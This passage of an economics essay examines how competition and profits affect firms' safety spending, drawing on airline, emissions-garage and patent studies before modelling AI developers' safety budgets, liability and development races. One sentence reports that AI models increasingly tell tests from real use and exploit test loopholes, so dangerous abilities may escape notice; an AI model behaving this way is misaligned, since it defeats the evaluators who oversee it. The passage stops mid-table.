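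The estimates for Bell are less certain than the overall increase because they compare a single company with a weighted average of others. The mix of companies in that average was different for total patents and for highly cited ones. The fall in Bell's total patents does not seem to reflect a smaller research budget. AT&T's research spending rose from about $2 billion a year at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a magazine report that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote.

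Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, of about 15 per cent, in oil technology after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Both companies had controlled something their competitors needed, telephone networks in one case and oil transport in the other. These cases are strong evidence that innovation can increase when a monopolist loses the power to shut out rivals. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rents alone, since a monopolist with high rents but no such power could not stop outsiders from innovating.

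Some evidence also supports Schumpeter's argument about money. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study by Kang (2020) of American cartels, groups of firms that had illegally agreed to keep prices high. The firms innovated more while their cartels operated than after the authorities broke the cartels up. Kang argues that the extra profits helped the firms pay for research.

### New products and careful firms

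The profit that makes a monopolist reluctant to innovate could also make it cautious about a dangerous product. The monopolist in the first example would gain only 6 from launching a risky replacement, and might lose its existing profits of 10 if there were an accident. An outsider would gain 16 and have no existing profits to lose. But if the monopolist expected a rival to launch first, its existing profits would become a reason to hurry, because it would lose half of them by waiting. This pressure is stronger when several firms race for a single prize.

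None of the studies measured how careful the firms were. A patent for a safer brake counts the same as one for a faster engine, unless later patents cite one more often than the other. Patents also don't show how thoroughly a firm tests a product before selling it. Firms in a competitive industry could produce more patents while spending less on testing, or they could increase both if customers could see which products were safer.

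## Airlines and emissions-testing garages: safety that customers can or cannot see

Patents are poor evidence of how careful a firm is, but accident records and inspection results are better. Airlines and the garages that test car emissions have long records of both kinds. Airline passengers want a safe flight but cannot check the maintenance, whereas drivers can see at once whether their car has passed its test and want it to pass even if it pollutes.

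### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes, with its accidents in the following year. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in the same year.

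A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so lasting differences in management quality cannot explain it. Furlong and Kwan could not rule out that explanation for banks.

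Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious injury or damage, at 26 of the airlines from 1981 to 1986. The next table uses her estimates for each airline over time to show the predicted changes when an airline's margin rises by 5 points.

| Flights a year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
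| Over 225,000 | no clear effect | 4% more |

The differences in the accident column could be due to chance, but those in the incident column are too large for that. But airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them.

Rose suggests three reasons why low profits might make an airline less safe. The airline may lack the money for training and maintenance, its owners may care less about accidents when it is close to bankruptcy, or it may have less to gain from a good reputation. She could not separate these reasons with her data. The year-to-year pattern fits a shortage of money better than a loss of franchise value. Suppose an airline expects rents of 5 per cent of its revenue every year. With a discount factor of 0.95, its franchise is worth a full year's revenue. One year without rents removes only a twentieth of that, so the owners still have almost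 as much to lose, but the airline has much less cash to spend.

Later evidence complicates the pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that managers close to a profit target cut costs to reach it. But if owners in trouble generally gamble for resurrection, it is harder to explain why airlines with very poor results were safe.

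### Safer flying after deregulation

In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of air fares and routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that the accident rate per departure was 54 per cent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, although many people had feared that competition would reduce profits and make airlines skimp on safety. At established airlines, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 per cent between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, so there was no sign that these airlines had neglected maintenance.

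Deregulation probably did not cause the fall in airline accident rates after 1978. Rates had been falling since the 1950s as aircraft and air traffic control got better, and after deregulation they stayed close to the earlier trend.

That trend can easily hide an effect of profits. If deregulation cut every airline's margin by 5 points, Rose's main estimate implies that it raised accidents by about 5 per cent. Without deregulation, the accident rate would then have fallen by 56 per cent instead of 54, a difference too small to detect in figures that vary so much from year to year.

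Federal rules also limited how far an airline could cut safety spending. Congress had deregulated fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set minimum standards for crews, equipment and maintenance. Suppose an airline would choose to spend $12 a flight on safety in a good year and $7 in a bad one. If the rules require $10, its spending falls by $2 instead of $5, so profits still affect safety, but much less than they would without the rules. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines most closely, which could explain why their profits had no clear effect on accidents. Large airlines may also find it easier to borrow in a bad year.

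Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, show how much safety rules can matter. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate, and most of the improvement was in the kinds of accidents the new rules addressed.

Most studies found that new airlines' total accident rate was no worse than that of established airlines. But in 1979–86 a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. Only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal crash, and each had one, so the gap is weak evidence of how careful new airlines generally were.

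### When a reputation keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain when a seller will keep its promises about quality even if no court enforces them. Suppose it earns a premium of m a year above the cost of making a good product. It could save c once by selling a poor product at the same price, but every customer would find out and never return. At an interest rate of r, the lost premiums are worth m/r, so the seller stays honest if

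c ≤ m/r.

At 5 per cent interest, a premium of 2 a year is worth 40, and the seller will not cheat to save anything less. This is the franchise-value argument with customers in place of the bank regulator. (In the full model, a seller who cheats also sells more units, so the premium may have to be larger.)

If competition drives the price down to the cost of good quality, m is zero and the seller always cheats. Customers who understand this will not trust a seller who charges that price. Klein and Leffler therefore argue that the premium can survive even when anyone can enter the market. New sellers cannot win customers by charging less, so they compete by spending on advertising, signs and other things that lose their value if customers leave. Insured depositors, by contrast, have no such reason to distrust a bank that offers an unusually high interest rate.

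A reputation also fails to protect customers if everyone knows when the seller will close. In its last year, the seller has no later sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers expect this and pay only what poor quality is worth. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If the closing date is uncertain, a price premium can still give the seller a reason to maintain quality.

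For airlines, the main difficulty is that customers may never discover the cheating. If they discover it only with probability z, the condition becomes c ≤ z × m/r. Suppose an airline with a franchise worth 40 can save 1 by neglecting maintenance, which adds one percentage point to its chance of a crash. If passengers could inspect the maintenance records and would leave for good, the airline would lose 40. If they learn of the neglect only from a crash, its expected loss is 0.4, less than the 1 it saves, so neglect is profitable.

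Even a crash does not drive passengers away for long. Rose cites a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman of fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985. The study estimated that the airline lost traffic equal to about 10 to 15 per cent of one month's total, mostly within two months, though the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, the DC-10's share of bookings was back to within 10 per cent of its earlier level.

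Savage argues in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines rarely compete on safety because passengers may recognise a notoriously dangerous airline but cannot rank the others. If they could, one airline could charge more for exceptional safety while another sold cheaper, riskier flights. As it is, an airline that spent more on safety could not charge more for it, while one that spent less would save money at once and might not crash for years. Minimum standards are useful because an inspector can check training and maintenance before anyone is hurt.

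### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, which private garages carry out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It measured competition by the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. That number averaged 1.6. Of the cars tested, 93 per cent passed.

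Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year. They found that each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, or about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect. They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had had a rival nearby.

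The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can offer an easier test. For example, a mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer and test the car before the fault shows up again. Drivers were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year if their car had failed, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than the test fee. The garage therefore passes dirty cars to protect its future profits, and the resulting pollution harms other people.

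Several comparisons support this explanation:

- Cars built before 2001 could take the test with two of their computer's self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. Erasing the codes was therefore more likely to work on older cars. Each extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.25 points, but had almost no effect on newer cars.

- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and extra rivals had no clear effect on whether their cars passed.

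- At garages in their first year, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times as much as at established garages. New garages had few customers to lose and many to win, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

- Some organisations, such as police departments and universities, run garages that test only their own vehicles. These garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Their pass rate was in fact about 0.8 points lower for each one, which competition cannot explain. Crowded districts probably differ in other ways that affect the results.

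Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition causes the leniency. But another explanation would have to account for why the effect appears in older and ordinary cars and not in newer or luxury ones.

A garage that cheats risks its franchise, because the state can take away its licence. But in 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting fewer than one garage in 50. An honest garage was much more likely to lose a customer than a cheating one was to lose its licence. A local monopoly makes a garage stricter mainly because it can fail a car with less risk of losing the customer, who has fewer other places to go, rather than because it has more to lose.

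### When competition makes firms more careful

A monopoly may not supply the right amount of safety even if customers can see it. In a 1975 paper, Spence showed that prices do not reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. A monopolist considers how much more the customers closest to leaving would pay for extra safety, while the benefit to society depends on its average value to all customers.

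Suppose an airline charges its 100 passengers the same fare and wants to keep them all. A safety improvement costs $10 per passenger. Half the passengers would fly even at a much higher fare, and the other half would stop flying if the fare rose by more than the improvement is worth to them.

| Value to committed passengers | Value to passengers who might leave | Average value | Most the fare can rise | What the airline does |
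|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $5 | $17.50 | $5 | rejects a worthwhile improvement |
| $1 | $15 | $8 | $15 | makes an improvement that costs more than it is worth |

A regulator who wants to correct this needs to know the average value, which the airline's sales do not show.

Whether competition makes firms more careful therefore depends on what customers want and what they can observe. If customers want safety and can recognise it, a careless firm loses business to its rivals. If they cannot recognise it, firms can save money by neglecting it, and thin profits may add to the pressure to do so. Some customers want something that harms other people, as drivers do when they seek an easy emissions test. Better information then makes the problem worse, because it helps them find the most lenient garage.

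In other industries, competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that had committed misconduct later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only under competitive pressure. Customers who learn of misconduct can punish it more easily if they have another firm to buy from.

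## What kind of spending AI safety is

Frontier AI developers use "safety" for activities that have little in common economically. Guarding a model against theft protects the developer's own profits, while stopping a chatbot from inventing facts makes it a better product. Research into keeping AI systems under human control may help every developer, including those that paid nothing for it. Each of the earlier cases resembles only part of this spending, and more competition should affect the parts differently.

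### Protection, quality and shared research

Protection is spending that reduces the developer's own losses. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a serious failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. The franchise-value hypothesis applies most directly to this kind of spending. A developer will spend more to secure its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, if it would lose more future profit from their theft. Competition that reduces those profits should therefore also reduce the security budget.

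A developer that spends on safety to protect itself has reason to prevent harm to other people only as far as that harm would also hurt the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long list of risks in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to anyone else. That is normal for a document written for investors, who bear only the company's own losses.

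Quality is safety that customers want and will pay for. A business that uses a model to answer customers' questions loses money when the answers are wrong, so it will pay more for a reliable model or switch to a better one. More competition should make developers spend more on quality, provided that buyers can recognise it, which airline passengers generally cannot. Some buyers want less safety. A criminal planning a fraud prefers a model that refuses nothing, just as some drivers look for an easy emissions test.

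Recognising a safe model is becoming harder even for experts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Customers can compare how often two models get an invoice wrong, but they cannot reward a developer for avoiding dangers that even experts cannot reliably measure.

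Shared research produces results that other developers can use without paying. Much of it concerns alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Suppose a new method would save the industry $12 million a year in accident losses and cost $5 million a year to develop. A sole developer would pay for it, but if three equal developers shared the market, each would save only $4 million, so none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but each would be better off if the other two paid.

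More competition should therefore reduce shared research, although most evidence from studies of innovation suggests that competition increases innovation. The inventors in those studies could usually patent their results or sell products based on them. An AI developer can similarly keep a safety method secret and use it to win customers, but its rivals' models then remain as dangerous as before.

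A good reputation can be shared in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, a developer's spending on safety protects its rivals' sales as well as its own. The developer has less reason to spend because it gets only part of the benefit.

### Sorting real activities

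The next table shows where the main safety activities belong and what more competition between developers should do to them, other things being equal.

| Activity | Main kind | Also belongs to | Expected effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harmful or false answers | Quality | Protection, if victims can sue | More work on errors that customers notice, less on harm to others |
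| Testing before release | Protection | Quality, if customers trust the results | Less, if testing postpones sales |
| Securing model weights | Protection | Shared research, if developers exchange defences | Less, if there are smaller profits to protect |
| Monitoring models in use | Protection | Quality, if customers want misuse stopped | More where customers ask for it, otherwise less |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Shared research | Quality, if it makes models more useful | Less published work, more work that improves the product |
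| Delay | Protection | Shared research, if others use the extra time | Less, if customers can go to a rival |

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This supports the entry on testing.

Safety work and commercial work overlap most in alignment research. One common technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and also to follow ordinary instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A developer under competitive pressure has good reason to fund this work and call it safety. Its safety budget could grow even while it cuts safety research that has no commercial use.

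Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a shift. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, conclude that the boundary between safety work and capability work, which makes models more powerful, is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss some capability work, partly because companies could redescribe their activities to avoid a limit on capability work.

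*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, simulates a regulator that must set the share of a developer's computing power for safety research before it knows how well that research works. (He is not the Gan who studied the Texas thrifts.) If safety work did not also advance capability, the fixed rule left the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule tested. If safety work might also advance capability, the probability could be up to 5.9 points higher than under the best rule. The regulator would have set the safety share too low, because safety work that also advances capability slows progress less than it appears to.

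### Competition between the businesses that use a model

Many of a developer's customers are businesses that compete with one another. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several such businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots cut their costs but sometimes make mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The model has four stages:

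1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the language model.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/E^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b determines how expensive accidents are, and E is the amount of useful safety training. A higher β means accidents fall faster as training increases. The agency's own training counts in full towards E, while the provider's counts for less because its data are less relevant to any one agency's work.

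Each agency adds training until a little more would cost as much as it saves. If doubling the training halves the accidents (β = 1), each agency chooses an amount of training proportional to the square root of A, where A measures how much its profit rises when its cost per sale falls.

Part of that extra profit comes from rivals, because an agency with fewer accidents can sell more, partly to customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Tsoy's formulas then imply that for every $7 an agency gains by cutting its accident costs, the other four lose $4 in total. The industry gains only $3, but the agency decides based on the full $7. Competition between the agencies therefore generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

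More rivals can still mean less safety. The next table applies the formulas to two agencies and to five, assuming they do at least some of the training themselves. The level that two competing agencies choose is set at 100.

| Level of safety training | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What the agencies choose | 100 | 83 |
| What would maximise industry profit | 87 | 54 |
| What would maximise industry profit plus consumers' benefit | 115 | 86 |

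With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and so has fewer sales on which to recover the cost of training. The five overspend by more from the industry's point of view, yet their chatbots are less safe. In this example, they also spend slightly less than would be best for the industry and consumers together, even though that measure does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

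The provider may spend too little for a different reason. In the main version of the model, it bears none of the cost of accidents, so it gains from safety only by charging higher fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $100 million and save five agencies $30 million each, or $150 million in total. The provider pays for the training before it negotiates fees. If it can then obtain only half of the savings, it collects $75 million and loses $25 million. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the training, but they can't do so when each negotiates separately.

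This problem shrinks when there are many agencies, because the provider can sell the same training to all of them. With enough agencies, the provider may do so much training that they add none of their own, and further agencies then make the language model safer. Selling to a whole industry thus lets the provider keep some of the benefit of shared research that a company would normally lose to others. If several providers divided the agencies between them, each would have fewer customers to recover the cost from. But agencies could also leave an unsafe provider more easily, so the overall effect of competition between providers is unclear.

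In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the agencies never reduces total safety training, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Actual standards are still mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions were making such practices legally required.

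Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data increase. The argument depends on the agencies losing money when something goes wrong, so it gives them no reason to pay for safeguards against a disaster that would mainly hurt people who are not their customers.

### What developers spend

Companies publish little about their safety budgets, and most of the available figures are promises, proposals or assumptions. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to see how developers divide their compute, and gives some figures of its own. Li Gan collects several other numbers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of a company's report.

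| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety | The company's estimate for one week in 2026, based on best-effort labels |
| 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, over four years, for aligning superintelligent AI | A promise |
| At least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use | A recommendation by Bengio and other researchers in 2024 |
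| 5% of a developer's compute for safety research | Li Gan's assumption |
| 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for research that does not advance capability | Larsen and Dean's example |

Only the first row measures actual spending, and it covers a single week, which may be unusual. Li Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers, but this includes free users and internal use as well as research. If research took 60 to 75 per cent of all compute spending and the week was typical, then safety roughly received about 4 per cent of the total, or $200 million to $250 million a quarter, excluding salaries.

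OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement. If its total compute later grew to eight times that amount, the entire four-year pledge would equal 2.5 per cent of the new total.

The share of its resources that a company reports devoting to safety can also change with the definition of safety. Larsen and Dean count safeguard classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, separately from research. In their example, a company could truthfully report that it devotes either 4 or 8 per cent of its compute to safety. Both figures would leave out the cost of delay. According to Li Gan, Anthropic told investors that it has postponed releases so that safety measures could keep up, but the lost sales do not appear in any safety budget.

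Even an accurate percentage would not show how much safety the money buys. Li Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety at its usual spending needs no dedicated compute, and that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Other assumptions would give a different figure, and there are no good measurements for choosing between them.

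Information about staff is even weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of developers' publications into safety, capabilities and other topics. The results are hard to compare across companies because Google DeepMind keeps an index of its papers, while the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic rely on posts on their websites. Companies may also publish safety research more readily than work that would help a competitor, so safety's share of publications may be higher than its share of staff time.

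Grants to outside researchers have been small compared with the cost of compute. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced a $10 million programme for research on aligning superintelligent AI. If the estimate above is roughly right, Anthropic probably spends that much on safety compute in less than a week.

Better figures would require common definitions and outside checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring and auditing their models, but Li Gan notes that the accord does not set any amount of compute for safety.

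### How much of a large harm a developer would pay

Liability makes developers pay for some of the harm to others, which gives them a reason to spend on protection. In the United States, victims mostly rely on state law and usually have to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. This is difficult if a criminal misused the model, or if experts disagree about what a careful developer would have done.

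European law will be stricter in some respects. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers of software, including AI systems, liable for defects even if they were not careless. It covers deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost data. Only individuals can claim, so a business that lost money would need another legal basis. A producer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because its developers do not fully understand it.

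Developers sometimes pay large sums. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit. Where such promises protect business customers, the provider bears part of the cost of accidents, unlike the provider in Tsoy's main model. Tsoy finds broadly similar results when the provider is liable for accidents.

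Even an unlimited promise to pay for harm is worth no more than the company can pay. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would cover a $10 billion accident in full, but at most 13 per cent of a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm. The company might raise more by borrowing or selling shares, though probably not easily after such a disaster. It has also committed to buying about $800 billion of compute, so its suppliers would want some of the same money.

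Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. More capital could increase their capacity, but insurers would still not know which safeguards work, so they could not charge careful developers lower premiums.

Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Liability would not work in the worst of these cases, however much money or insurance a firm had, because nobody would be left to sue.

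## Profits still to be won: why AI developers race

The franchise-value hypothesis is about rents that a firm already earns. Frontier AI developers are worth enormous sums but make little or no profit, so their investors have paid mostly for future profits. A developer would earn some of those profits even if it never led the field. These are part of its present stake, the value it would lose in a disaster, so they give it a reason to be careful. Developers also have a reason to hurry, because the other profits are a prize that will go only to a developer that gets ahead of its rivals.

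### Revenue, losses and market value

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but would have made a profit of about $2.6 billion without share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

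| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Value of the company in November | $1.3 trillion or $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts all sales its cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The valuations also have different bases. OpenAI's is the price at which it is raising money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's is based on its share price, which closed at about $97 on 19 November, its first day of public trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the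 biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. Both give the same share price, so they must use different share counts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a secure lead. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but noted that the lead could be brief. By November, OpenAI had regained momentum with new models and price cuts, while Anthropic's growth had slowed. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

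The market as a whole is not very concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a Herfindahl index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, about what eight or nine equal firms would produce. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But the index is based on shares of use, and a developer with many users may earn nothing from them.

### How much of the value is present stake?

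Anthropic's adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year. If all of it were rent and lasted forever, it would be worth about $200 billion at the discount factor of 0.95 used in the banking example. That is 12 per cent of the higher valuation and 16 per cent of the lower one. By the same measure, OpenAI has no present stake, although it is valued at more than a trillion dollars.

This calculation can overstate or understate the rent. The adjusted profit does not subtract share-based pay, which is a real cost, or the return that investors could earn elsewhere, so the true rent is smaller. But Anthropic's costs also include research for models it has not yet sold. It could earn much more for a while by stopping that research, but its customers would soon have better models to switch to. Its profits are not a secure franchise because they depend on keeping up with its rivals.

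Profits from future growth are harder to classify. If demand for AI rises fast enough, even a developer in third place may become very profitable, and those future profits are part of what it already has to lose. Its share price combines them with the profits that only a leader would earn, so the price cannot show how large each part is.

Anthropic's spending commitments make its stake less secure. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A bank can usually protect a valuable franchise by lending less for a while, but a developer with commitments on this scale needs its revenue to keep growing, and a long pause might ruin it even if no accident occurred.

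Some AI developers have other businesses to protect. Google earns large profits from search advertising, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also launches rockets. Those businesses could survive defeat in AI but would suffer in a catastrophe, so their owners have more to lose from one. That could make the owners more patient, unless they expect AI to destroy the older business too, as it might with search.

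### The safest a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this causes a disaster, leaving everyone with nothing, is 1 minus the winning team's s.

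In the model, enmity (e) is how bad a team considers losing to a rival compared with a disaster. It ranges from 0, if the team does not mind who wins, to 1, if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to stay behind as long as

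s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than e. A small lead is dangerous because the leader cannot slow down without losing it.

Enmity (e) rises with the size of the prize. If every surviving developer keeps a stake of B and the winner also gets a prize of Π, then e is Π/(B + Π). With a lead of 0.3 and a prize three times the stake, e is 0.75 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the stake lowers that chance to 50 per cent, and removing the stake raises it to 70 per cent.

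Sharing the prize has the same effect as raising the stake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose firms have no stake and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. If they all pledge half the prize, each dollar of it is worth 80 cents to the winner and 30 cents to each loser. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from joining such a pledge, especially when the race is dangerous. But the pledge depends on the winner keeping its word, and the winner may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

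### When a developer would accept a month's delay

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026), a head start improves a developer's chances but doesn't decide the outcome. This model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A larger share gets the developer through the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research.

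The danger is a monthly rate, and cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates over the whole period. A rate of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If none happens, each developer has B, and one of them also wins Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In the main example κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55 per cent of the time.

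Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every developer took a month longer. Suppose there are three developers, all level, with a prize of three times the stake and a discount rate, r, of 0.25 per cent a month. If one of them alone takes a month longer, three things change:

1. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it r, or 0.25 per cent of their value.

2. Its chance of the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N², from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. With a prize of 3B, this costs it 0.05B. It expected B plus a third of 3B, or 2B, so it loses 2.5 per cent of that. The general formula for this loss is κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB).

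3. The industry's cumulative hazard falls, but only by V/N, because the developer has slowed one of N projects. A fall of 0.01 in cumulative hazard raises the chance of survival, and with it the value of everything the developer expects, by about 1 per cent.

The developer accepts the delay if the gain from lower hazard is at least as large as the two losses. Multiplying both sides by N gives Li Gan's result:

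V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

In the example, V/3 must be at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.25 per cent. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, this means that a developer would slow down on its own only if it expected a month's delay by everyone to cut that chance by at least about two percentage points. If the developers agreed to slow down together, nobody's chance of the prize would change and they would count the whole fall in hazard, so they would accept a month's delay if V were at least r, or 0.25 per cent.

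| Stake of each developer, B | Prize, Π | Smallest V at which one developer accepts a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15.75% |
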